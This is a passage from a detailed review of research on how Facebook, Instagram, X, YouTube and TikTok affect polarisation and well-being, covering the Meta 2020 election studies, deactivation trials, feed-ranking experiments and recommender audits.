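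Pooling the two estimates gives about −0.03 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.05 to −0.01, which excludes zero. This analysis was not preregistered, and it singles out one outcome after the results are known, which the stricter standard was meant to guard against. The pooled estimate is therefore weak evidence that the platforms polarise people, but it is a good reason not to say the experiment showed that they do not.

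The participants were also unusual. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and fewer than 0.2% of them were in the main sample. The researchers weighted the sample to resemble US users in party, race, education and activity, but weighting could not correct for the absence of people who would not have left Facebook for any payment on offer. Those people may include some of the users Facebook affects most.

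### Mood and political adverts

The same experiment produced the finding, discussed earlier, that leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 SD. This finding appeared in April 2025, four and a half years after the election and 11 months after the political results. The researchers say they split the work because they could not properly present both sets of results in one paper.

For Instagram, Allcott and colleagues estimated an improvement of 0.041 SD, which did not meet the stricter standard. The effect was 0.111 SD for women aged 18 to 24. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating, but it is consistent with what Instagram's own surveys had suggested about young women. Averaged over both platforms and the three questions about happiness, depression and anxiety, the effect was equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead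 of "sometimes".

Some participants let the researchers track their phone use. Among them, people who left Instagram spent about 20 fewer minutes a day on it, but their total phone time did not fall because they used other apps instead. People who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of the time they saved on other apps. The experiment therefore mostly compared Instagram with substitutes such as TikTok and YouTube, and provides little evidence about the effect of using a phone less. If those apps are also bad for people's mood, giving up all of them could bring a larger benefit.

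In another part of the project, reported in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) removed political adverts from the feeds of random subsets of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users for six weeks before the election. They found no detectable effects, and could rule out changes above 0.043 SD in polarisation, knowledge or the perceived legitimacy of the election. This is less surprising given their finding that most presidential adverts went to the party's own supporters and that 46% of those seen by Facebook users in the comparison group were requests for donations.

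### Meta's reading of the results

When the first papers came out, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that they added to research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful" polarisation. The word "alone" makes the statement hard to refute. Hendrix and Barrett (2024), in *The Politics of Social Media Research*, call it a straw man, since serious critics say social media worsens existing divisions, not that it created them.

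Some of the academics objected to Meta's interpretation, and so did *Science*, which had published three of the papers. Wagner agreed with the journal that Clegg had claimed more than the evidence supported. Meta had also wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers were public, but held it back after Stroud and Tucker protested. The agreement gave the academics control over the papers but did not restrict what Meta could say about them.

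After the deactivation results, Meta again said that the research showed little impact on key political attitudes. Matthew Gentzkow, one of the economists who led the experiment, said it could not establish whether social media had caused polarisation over a decade. He told Hendrix and Barrett that no experiment of this kind could recreate a world without Facebook, in which news outlets and politicians had never adapted to it.

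Hendrix and Barrett think Facebook's leaked documents are far more compelling than the experiments. That is true for some questions, such as how ranking affected political parties' campaigning. The documents also show that, before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Facebook failed to enforce its rules against groups that promoted violence. But they contain little evidence on whether seeing such content changed ordinary users' attitudes, and the experiments are better evidence on that question. Meta could fairly have claimed that three months with a different feed did not make people detectably less partisan.

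### The emergency ranking changes

In September 2024, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues raised a more technical objection to the experiments. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, they pointed out that the paper on chronological feeds had not accounted for temporary changes Facebook made to its ranking after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. They found that these changes had systematically reduced misinformation on Facebook. The changes were among the emergency measures that Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta’s Break Glass Measures* describes as "break glass" measures.

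This matters because Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with whatever ranking Facebook was using at the time. If, for example, untrustworthy sources supplied 3% of a normal ranked feed, 2% of a feed under emergency ranking and 4% of a chronological feed, the chronological feed would normally contain a third more untrustworthy content than the ranked one. But if the emergency ranking were in force for half of the experiment, the ranked feed would average 2.5%, and the chronological feed would appear to contain 60% more. Readers could conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm limits misinformation better than it does. Przemyslaw Grabowicz, one of the critics, told University College Dublin that the paper gave this impression.

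*Science* published the criticism with an editorial, and the original authors responded in an eLetter, a short online reply. According to Courthouse News, Wagner told the journal's editor that Facebook had publicly said it was changing its algorithm, but that the researchers had not widely discussed the matter.

People with chronological feeds did see more untrustworthy content than people with the ranked feeds of that autumn, and the criticism does not change that. But the figure is hard to apply to other periods. Comparing the gap between the two feeds in October with the gap after election day would help, because a similar gap would mean the emergency changes had made little difference.

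The objection has mixed implications for the findings on attitudes. If the emergency ranking showed the comparison group unusually little misinformation, the groups differed more in their exposure to it than they normally would have, yet their attitudes did not diverge. That is evidence against a large, rapid effect of misinformation. But the surveys after the election cannot show how people would have reacted to the ordinary ranking during weeks of false claims about fraud. The deactivation experiment is less affected because it ended as the votes were being counted.

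Bagchi and colleagues also warn that a company that knows it is being studied could change its algorithm to look better. They note that it could learn what researchers are measuring from a preregistration, for example, although in this project Meta staff were co-authors and already knew. Facebook's changes in this case don't need that explanation, since it had an obvious reason to act against false claims about the vote. But outsiders need a dated record of ranking changes to interpret any experiment on a live platform, and companies do not have to announce such changes.

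### "Independence by permission"

In an article for *Science*, Wagner called the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path breaking", but concluded that the partnership was not a model for others because the academics had only "independence by permission".

He judged the project against several conditions for independent research. It failed two outright, because Meta paid for the work and the academics did not have the raw data. The academics did better on a third condition, learning how the platform works from people inside it. However, former Meta employees told him that the company's researchers would answer questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

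In one such incident, a group of academics asked Meta for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted their paper, a Meta researcher said that network data would have been possible and that another team on the project was using some. Wagner told Hendrix he could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

A company that cannot block a result can still influence when the public hears it. Meta's researchers told Wagner that they expected the feed experiments to be the least likely to find large effects, and they recommended finishing those papers first. So the first headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. But the academics agreed to this order, and there was also an innocent reason for it, because the experiments were easier to analyse and more likely to interest leading journals.

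The academics' lack of raw data is more worrying because errors in company data may be neither rare nor easy to spot. Social Science One, an earlier partnership that two American professors set up with Facebook in 2018, gave approved researchers a vast dataset on links shared on the platform. In 2021, after researchers had been using the data for well over a year, the Italian media researcher Fabio Giglietto noticed that its figures did not match a report Facebook had published on its most widely viewed content. Facebook then apologised and admitted that the dataset left out about half of its US users, those whose political leanings it could not infer.

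The omission seems to have been accidental, but it was serious for research on politics because the missing users were probably less partisan than the rest. Giglietto could detect it only because a second set of figures existed. Researchers have continued to use Meta's data on links. *Beyond the share button* (Giglietto and Marino, 2026), for example, used it to analyse how sharing turned into views for 130,448 widely circulated links.

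The University of Michigan's Social Media Archive has released data from the 2020 Facebook and Instagram election study (*Data from Facebook, Instagram study on 2020 presidential election released*, 2023). Other researchers can use the release to check the statistics, but not whether Meta recorded, classified and extracted the data correctly.

Hendrix and Barrett report that Meta said it had no plans to allow another wave of election research in 2024, so nobody could repeat the experiments under a different ranking system and in a different campaign. Legal rights to data, discussed in later sections, would make researchers less dependent on a company's goodwill.

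### What neither side could have done alone

Meta was technically able to run all these experiments alone. Its researchers wanted outside partners largely because they knew that academics and policymakers would be slow to believe the company's own account. Their academic partners needed Meta to alter the feeds of tens of thousands of people and record what each person saw.

Nyhan and colleagues combined those records with survey answers, so they could follow the effect of ranking from what people saw to what they believed. With the survey answers alone, they could not have told whether attitudes stayed the same because the content had little influence or because the feed had hardly changed. Participants also did not know which feed they had, so the experiment avoided much of the problem with expectations that Meta had complained about in Project Mercury.

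The project also let researchers check cheaper, non-experimental methods, such as comparing heavy users with light users, against an experiment. Allcott and colleagues applied standard versions of these methods to their own participants and found that the results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions. Outsiders therefore cannot assume that such studies exaggerate harm and adjust their estimates downwards.

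Records for the whole platform let researchers answer questions about exposure that they couldn't answer with samples of volunteers. One of the first papers, "Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook", tracked political news links among 208 million US adults on the platform. Liberal and conservative audiences were further apart in what they saw than in what they could have seen, and furthest apart in what they clicked on or shared. This is direct evidence of a divided information environment, though it doesn't separate the effects of ranking from those of users' own choices. Most sources of misinformation had mainly conservative audiences.

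A 2026 paper by Appel, Kim and colleagues, summarised in CSMaP's *US 2020 Election Study*, measured the reach of 49 deceptive networks, groups of accounts that hid who was behind them for political or financial gain. The networks reached at least 37 million US Facebook users, or 15% of active adults, and three of them accounted for more than 70% of the people reached. Ordinary accounts helped by resharing the networks' posts. To measure this reach, the researchers needed to know which accounts were fake and who had seen their posts, and only Meta had the viewing records.

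The publication agreement mattered as much as the data, because it meant Meta could not stop the academics from publishing their deactivation results. Anyone can now read how large the benefit was, how uncertain the estimate is and which groups seemed to gain most. Meta had earlier been able to stop Project Mercury, and the public learned of its result only through a lawsuit.

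## Experiments run without the platforms' cooperation

Outside researchers can pay people to leave Facebook without Meta's help, and they were running deactivation trials before Meta took part in one. They can also change people's feeds, either through a setting the platform already offers or through software in the user's browser. These experiments are mostly smaller than the ones run with Meta, but no company decides which changes the researchers may test.

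### Paying people to leave

The best-known deactivation trial took place before the 2018 US midterm elections. Allcott and colleagues recruited 2,743 Facebook users through adverts and asked how much money they would need to stay off the site for four weeks. From the 61% who would accept less than $102, they picked a random group, paid its members $102 each to deactivate their accounts, and kept the rest as a comparison group. After the elections they surveyed both groups again.

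"The Welfare Effects of Social Media" found that leaving Facebook improved well-being by 0.09 SD, lowered knowledge of the news by 0.19 SD and lowered an index of political polarisation by 0.16 SD. People who left spent less time online overall and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. Once they were free to return, they used Facebook much less than the comparison group and valued it less. The paper suggests that the usual estimates of how much people gain from Facebook may therefore be too high.

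The polarisation index combined several outcomes. Leavers became less polarised in their views on policy and saw less one-sided news, but their hostility towards the other party did not fall significantly. The trial is therefore weaker evidence about affective polarisation than the 0.16 SD figure suggests.

Trials in other countries have reproduced the effects on mood and knowledge more reliably than the effect on polarisation. During the 2022 French presidential election, 1,117 people deactivated Facebook and 1,129 did not. According to Scimex's *Deleting your Facebook may increase your well-being but reduce your political knowledge*, those who deactivated it reported slightly higher well-being and knew less about politics, but were no less polarised. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that in another trial, in Bosnia and Herzegovina, leaving Facebook increased animosity towards other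 groups. The effect seemed to depend on how ethnically mixed people's surroundings were. People whose neighbours all belong to one ethnic group may have contact with other groups mainly through Facebook.

Psychologists have also run many small trials in which people cut down on or quit social media, and these report larger benefits. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten trials with 1,491 participants in total and found that depressive symptoms fell by 0.25 SD (95% CI 0.10 to 0.41). *Am I Happier Without You?* (Liu, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) estimated the overall gain in well-being from a social media "detox" at 0.23 SD. Both figures are about four times the benefit of leaving Facebook before the 2020 election.

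Some of this gap is probably an artefact. The ten trials averaged about 75 people per group, enough to reliably detect only effects of about 0.46 SD or larger. Trials this small tend to exaggerate the effect when they reach significance, and journals prefer to publish significant results. May and colleagues adjusted for this bias, but such adjustments rest on guesses about unpublished trials. As in Project Mercury, participants also knew whether they had given something up.

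But part of the gap may be real. Giving up several platforms at once could help more than leaving Instagram for TikTok, and some trials recruited people who had more to gain. For example, the 220 young people in *Limiting Social Media Use Decreases Depression, Anxiety, and Fear of Missing Out* (Davis and Goldfield, 2025) were already in emotional distress. May and colleagues attribute 47% of the variation between trials to real differences in their effects, so 0.25 SD is an average of effects that probably differ a good deal between groups.

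Researchers also disagree about how long a break must last. After Babel's *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments* criticises an earlier analysis that found no reliable benefit. It objects that the analysis mixed very short breaks with reductions lasting weeks, although people may feel worse in their first days away because of withdrawal. May and colleagues found no relation between a trial's length and its effect, which counts against the withdrawal theory, but ten trials are too few to rule it out.

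### What X's ranking selects

Deactivation trials can't isolate the effect of ranking, because people who leave a platform lose their friends' news along with the ranking algorithm. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) isolated that effect by comparing two feeds for the same person. In February 2023, 806 US Twitter users installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown them. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated the tweets from both feeds, mixed in random order.

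Tweets from the engagement feed expressed 0.47 SD more anger and 0.24 SD more hostility towards the author's political opponents. They left readers feeling 0.17 SD worse about the other side. These standard deviations are of ratings of individual tweets, so the effects are not comparable with effects on people's general attitudes. The ratings also measure immediate reactions, which may not last.

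Milli and colleagues also asked participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Overall, participants slightly preferred the engagement feed's tweets (0.06 SD), but they valued its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed (−0.18 SD). This suggests that the angry political tweets in the engagement feed were not simply what users would have chosen on reflection.

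The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of about 20. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. However, nearly all the reduction in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' feelings about the two parties did not differ significantly between this feed and the engagement feed. A platform that ranked posts by what users say they want might make them happier but more insulated from opposing views.

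That risk may be avoidable. When many tweets had equal scores, Milli and colleagues broke the ties in favour of less hostile ones. This greatly reduced hostility without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. They had only 20 tweets per person to choose from, whereas a platform could search thousands for civil posts from political opponents.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

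*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such reactions add up to changed opinions. In summer 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers paid participants to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About 85% said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed.

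Among the 1,206 of these people who had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, switching to the algorithmic feed moved views on policy priorities and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Partisanship, affective polarisation and well-being did not change significantly.

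Among the other 3,759 participants, who already used the algorithm, switching it off had no detectable effect on political views (the estimate was 0.017 SD in the conservative direction). This part of the experiment had three times as many people, so the researchers would very probably have noticed if switching the algorithm off had reversed the effect of switching it on.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts the algorithm leads people to follow. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while posts from news organisations made up 26.7% of the chronological feed and 11.3% of the algorithmic one. People who switched to the algorithm started following more conservative activists. A return to a chronological feed would then have shown them 60% more posts from conservative accounts than people who had never switched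 saw. Long-term users of the algorithm had presumably followed such accounts already, so they kept seeing those accounts' posts after switching to a chronological feed.

This mechanism is plausible, but the people who chose the chronological feed may also have been easier to influence. Reweighting the two groups to match in age, education and similar traits did not remove the asymmetry, although it could not correct for personality differences. X could settle the question by randomly assigning users to one of the two feeds when they join.

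The shift seemed to occur mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. The feed's political lean would also affect Democrats differently. Epstein and colleagues found that the mismatch between X's feed and its users' values was especially large for Democrats. If Republicans move to the right while Democrats don't move, the parties grow further apart on policy even though neither side dislikes the other more than before.

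### Pushing hostile posts down

A browser extension lets researchers test rankings that no platform offers. When a participant opens X on a computer, the extension intercepts the posts before they appear on screen and sends them to the researchers' server, where a language model scores them. The server then reorders the posts, and the extension displays them as an ordinary feed. The control group's posts come back in their original order after the same delay, so a slower website can't explain any difference between the groups.

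*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that used this method with 1,256 X users in July and August 2024. *Science* published the work in 2025. The researchers looked for political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party and support for political violence. Such posts made up 10.6% of participants' feeds. After three days of ordinary use, the researchers moved these posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. Each change lasted a week and had its own control group.

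| | Hostile posts pushed down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts, compared with controls | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party after the experiment (0–100) | +2.1 points (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 points (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Anger while using X (0–100) | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and both come close to zero. However, the two experiments had separate control groups and moved attitudes in opposite directions, which makes a chance result less likely. The effects on anger had disappeared by the post-experiment survey. Nearly three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

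Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement. But people whose feeds ranked hostile posts lower liked 4.15% of posts, against 4.96% in the control group, and reshared 0.46%, against 0.74%. A larger trial might have shown that these losses were real. If so, they would worry a company, because a one-sixth fall in the rate of likes is far larger than the losses that made Instagram hesitate over Project Daisy.

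### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

To test more than one idea on more than one platform, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, held a competition for new ranking algorithms. They ran three of the entries and two rankings of their own on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time, again through a browser extension. The experiment lasted from September 2024 to February 2025, with 9,386 participants in the main sample. Each participant received either the usual feeds or one of these changes:

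- The first ranking moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- A variant also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content.
- "Challenging Stereotypes" replaced political posts with surprising ones, such as a liberal taking a typically conservative position.
- "Diverse Approval" replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable.
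- "Add News" inserted posts from 95 credible news sources with varied politics, until news made up as much as 15% of the feed.

On average, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because people felt cooler towards their own party. Only the ranking that moved down insults and outrage (0.042 SD) and "Add News" (0.044 SD) had significant effects individually. The researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence or news knowledge. "Add News" alone did not improve news knowledge either, but the quiz had only five headlines and may have missed small gains.

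The polarisation result is statistically fragile. Stray and colleagues registered ten main outcomes in advance, so the chance of at least one false positive would be about 40% if the outcomes were independent. The estimates for all five rankings showed less polarisation, which is encouraging, but the researchers compared all five with the same control group. If that group became more hostile by chance, all five rankings would look beneficial.

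People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, with a drop of 0.038 SD on an index covering topics such as meaningful connections and content that was bad for the world. "Add News" and "Challenging Stereotypes" accounted for most of the drop. Users may have missed the posts that these rankings replaced, or found the news upsetting. A platform could therefore make its users both less partisan and less satisfied.

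Stray and colleagues conclude that healthier rankings need not conflict with the companies' business model, because time spent on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes and on Reddit by 0.20. Since the extension changed all three sites at once, some people may have moved from Facebook and Reddit to X. An experiment that changed X alone would better estimate the commercial effect of adopting the ranking.

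### Why some experiments found effects and the 2020 studies did not

| Change to the feed | Platform and year | Change in feelings about the parties |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources pushed down | Facebook, 2020 | None detected |
| Algorithm switched off | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | None detected |
| Algorithm switched off | X, 2023 | None detected |
| Algorithm switched on | X, 2023 | None detected, but policy views moved right |
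| Hostile posts pushed down | X, 2024 | Other party rated 2.1 points warmer |
| Five "prosocial" rankings | Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | Gap between parties 1.5 points narrower |

The choice of platform cannot explain the whole pattern, because switching off the algorithm had as little effect on political attitudes on X as on Meta's platforms. The platform may matter when the algorithm is switched on, since X's ranking favoured conservative posts and another company's might not. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment on Facebook with people who were used to a chronological feed.

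The results may also depend on the year, which is harder to rule out. Leaving Facebook made people's policy views less polarised in 2018, but a similar experiment found almost no such change in 2020. The difference could be due to the political climate, chance, or the different comparison group used in 2020. During Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, a gunman tried to kill Trump and Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race, so hostile posts may have had an unusually strong effect. But the prosocial rankings also seemed to reduce polarisation over the following months, which suggests that the effect did not depend entirely on that summer.

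The difference in the content researchers altered best explains the contrast with the experiment on like-minded sources. Piccardi and colleagues' participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile by the researchers' definition. Pushing those posts down removed roughly 15 a day, while the 2020 experiment removed only about one uncivil post a day. The two teams defined hostility differently, so the comparison is rough, but definitions alone are unlikely to account for a tenfold difference.

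What a study finds also depends on which outcomes it measures. On X, the algorithm changed opinions about Trump and Ukraine without changing affective polarisation, so a study that measured only hostility between the parties would have found no effect. Measures of policy disagreement can also miss such a shift, because the distance between the parties' supporters stays the same if both groups move to the right by the same amount.

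Some of the apparent conflict arises because the two experiments used different thresholds for statistical significance. Affective polarisation fell slightly more in the 2020 deactivation experiment than under the prosocial rankings, but the falls missed the stricter threshold set by the economists who ran it. Stray and colleagues called their smaller estimate significant at the ordinary 5% level. Both estimates of the average effect are small and fairly similar, and neither establishes beyond doubt that the effect is above zero.

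### Phones, volunteers and the platforms' tolerance

Browser extensions work on computers, but most social media use happens in phone apps, so the measured effects are probably too small. Stray and colleagues recruited people who said that at least 30% of their social media use was on a computer. If someone sees the new ranking for only 30% of their use, and the effect is proportional to exposure, changing all of their use would reduce polarisation by 0.09 SD instead of 0.027 SD. Piccardi and colleagues avoided some of this dilution by telling participants to use X only in a browser, which may help explain why they found a larger effect in a week than Stray and colleagues did in months.

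People willing to install a researcher's software are also unusual. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 9,386 kept it for a week and 3,739 answered the last survey. Dropout did not differ between the groups, so it probably did not bias the comparison, but the people who stayed may respond differently from those who left.

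The prosocial experiment ran for six months, but participants had seen the new rankings for only about three or four months when they answered the last survey. Stray and colleagues think this was long enough for people to adjust, based on what companies have seen after ranking changes. They expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect, partly because politicians and influencers would adapt to it, but an experiment on scattered volunteers cannot test that.

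All of these feed experiments also depended on technical features that a company could remove. Gauthier and colleagues needed the chronological tab, and Milli and colleagues needed Twitter's data interface. Extensions rely on the format a site uses to send its posts. Because of a software fault, Stray and colleagues lacked reliable records of what people viewed on Facebook before September 2024, and they had to abandon some planned measures of engagement.

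Researchers working without a company's help also have fewer posts to rank. Stray and colleagues could reorder only the first few dozen posts that a platform had already selected, and had to collect replacements from lists of public accounts. Piccardi and colleagues took the hostile posts they added from other participants' feeds. The platforms can draw on everything their users post, so they could test stronger versions of the same changes. They could also run the tests on phones as well as computers.

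## Outside observation of feeds, users and populations

Researchers can also study a platform without changing anybody's feed, by recording what it recommends, following what people watch, or comparing populations before and after they gained access to it. Such studies can cover teenagers, extremists and years of use, which are hard to cover in experiments with paid volunteers. However, something other than the platform may explain the results.

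### Test accounts and donated data

In a *test-account audit*, researchers set up their own accounts, use them according to a plan and record what the platform recommends. For example, they can compare two accounts that differ only in stated age to see how age affects the recommendations. In *data donation*, users give researchers a copy of their own platform data, which Europeans can request under EU privacy law. *AutoLike* (2025) describes how researchers used histories donated by 347 TikTok users to estimate that 30–50% of the videos TikTok showed were personalised. Donated data record real behaviour, but researchers can't vary one factor at a time.

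It helps to check the results from test accounts against the data the platform holds on those accounts. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated, in early 2025, audits that other teams had run about three years before. One of those teams had concluded that following an account influenced recommendations most, but Mosnar's team found that watch time mattered most. The team then requested its test accounts' data from TikTok and found that the recommender may have ignored some of their likes and follows. Without that check, an auditor might have concluded that liking a video makes little difference. Results also changed completely with the choice of measure, so a single audit is weak evidence about how a platform works, especially a year later.

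### Extreme videos on YouTube

Critics have long accused YouTube of leading ordinary viewers down "rabbit holes", from mainstream videos to extremist ones. YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019 and said this had halved the watch time of borderline content and harmful misinformation that came from recommendations.

The first audits used accounts with no viewing history. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022) cites two of these, in which 5% and 16% of recommendation paths led from moderate channels to extreme ones. Because real users have a history, Haroon's team trained 100,000 test accounts. Each watched 100 videos of one political leaning for 30 seconds apiece, then followed YouTube's "up next" recommendations for up to 20 videos.

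*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) reports that the first video on the homepage matched the account's leaning 65.5% of the time for very right-wing accounts and 58.0% for very left-wing ones. Following the recommendations hardly made the videos more extreme. For very right-wing accounts, the average score of the right-wing videos they watched rose only from 0.77 to 0.79, on a scale where 1 is furthest right.

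However, channels that earlier researchers had classed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic became more common further along the trail of recommendations. They never exceeded 2.5% of recommendations, yet over 32% of the accounts encountered at least one, as did up to 40% of the very right-wing accounts. These figures are compatible because a 2.5% chance at each of 20 steps gives about a 40% chance of at least one encounter. The researchers wrote of "increasingly radical content" in their 2022 preprint, but reported no meaningful increase in ideological extremity in the published version.

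Real viewers' browsing histories gave more reassuring results. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) analysed the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. The share of watch time spent on far-right videos rose from 0.17% to 0.30%, but people's viewing did not become more extreme during a session, contrary to the rabbit-hole theory. People who watched far-right videos also tended to visit far-right websites. The histories did not include YouTube's recommendations, so YouTube might have been suggesting many extreme videos that viewers ignored.

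*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) filled that gap. In the second half of 2020, 1,181 Americans installed a browser extension that recorded the videos they watched and the recommendations shown beside those videos. The researchers looked for visits to "extremist" channels, such as white supremacist ones, and "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. They counted a visit as a rabbit hole only if it met four conditions, which the table adds one at a time.

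| Condition | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| It was a more extreme type of channel than the one they were watching | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| They did not subscribe to it | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| They did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Only 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. People who had scored high on hostile sexism in a survey two years earlier watched far more of these videos, which suggests that their attitudes did not come from what they watched in 2020. But earlier viewing could have shaped those attitudes, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that YouTube may have radicalised susceptible people before it changed its algorithm. YouTube also kept recommending extremist videos to the existing audience,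 as 41.1% of the recommendations beside extremist channels' videos were for more videos from such channels.

### Why scripted accounts and real viewers gave different pictures

Unlike people, who choose what to watch, test accounts watch whatever comes next. Suppose two of 20 recommended videos are extreme. An account that picks at random will watch an extreme one 10% of the time. Someone who finds each extreme video a tenth as appealing as each of the others will watch one about 1% of the time, and the system will learn to recommend fewer.

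Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West simulated this process in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023). When simulated users started with a far-right video and then chose at random, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. When users followed their own tastes, they watched less extreme content than they would have without a recommender. The simulation shows that both kinds of study could be right, but it assumes that tastes never change, so it can't test whether recommendations gradually make extreme videos more appealing.

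*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) combined the two methods. For each of 125 real users, most chosen because they watched far-right news, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from the user's history. One account then watched the user's next 60 videos, while the other three followed simple rules, such as always playing the top recommendation. On average, the accounts that relied on recommendations watched less partisan videos than the user had, and the gap was widest for the heaviest consumers of far-right news.

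This is good evidence that those users were choosing more partisan videos than YouTube was recommending to them. It doesn't show what they would have watched without recommendations, because they made their original choices with recommendations on the screen, and years of recommendations may have shaped their tastes.

Together, the studies make it unlikely that YouTube was leading many ordinary viewers to extremism after 2019. They provide much less evidence on whether extremist videos changed the small audience that watched them. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) addresses that question by pairing a year of viewing histories with surveys at the start and end. Only 52 participants became more extreme, while 286 did not change their views. The two groups watched different kinds of videos, but the sample is too small to separate the effect of the videos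 from the differences between the people who chose them.

### Newer audits of TikTok and X

TikTok's "For You" feed gives users less choice than YouTube does, so an account that passively watches it is a more realistic stand-in for a person. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues used new accounts on phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Each account watched up to 400 videos from channels aligned with one party, then spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended.

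*Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* reports that Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts saw attacks on their own party 14.2% of the time, compared with 5.8% for Republican accounts. Differences in likes, shares and follower counts did not explain the skew. But the videos used to train the Republican accounts came more often from independent creators, and those used to train the Democratic accounts came more often from officeholders, so TikTok may have learned a difference in style as well as politics. The researchers can't tell whether the company intended the skew. Of their 567 attempted runs, 244 failed their quality standard.

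Other auditors have compared what TikTok shows to accounts of different ages. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, used accounts with stated ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40 in France, Italy and Sweden. When the accounts only scrolled, a language model classed 24–28% of the videos shown to the 13-year-old accounts as harmful. In France the rate was about 23% at every age, which suggests that TikTok gave younger accounts there little extra protection.

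The rates are less reliable than that comparison. The model's labels matched those of human reviewers only moderately well, and its largest category of harm was sexually suggestive content, which many people would not put alongside self-harm. The accounts also scrolled every half-second to a second. Watch time is probably TikTok's most important signal, so the results show what TikTok offers an account that gave almost no sign of interest in anything, and a real 13-year-old's feed could be better or worse.

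Auditors can make test accounts more lifelike by letting a language model operate them. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 such accounts on X for 24 days, starting on election day in November 2024. GPT-4o operated each account as one of 14 characters built from census and political survey data, and selected whether to like each post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. The "For You" feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than the chronological feed. It amplified right-leaning posts for both left-wing and right-wing characters.

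This result agrees with what Gauthier and colleagues found in real users' feeds on X in 2023, so it is less likely to come from the way a language model imitates people. Morosini and colleagues note that "For You" also draws on posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of post order. Like every audit here, this one measured exposure rather than harm.

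### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

Facebook opened to US colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006, which let economists compare students who had just gained access with students who did not yet have it. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin combined the dates Facebook arrived at 775 colleges with a national survey of students' health.

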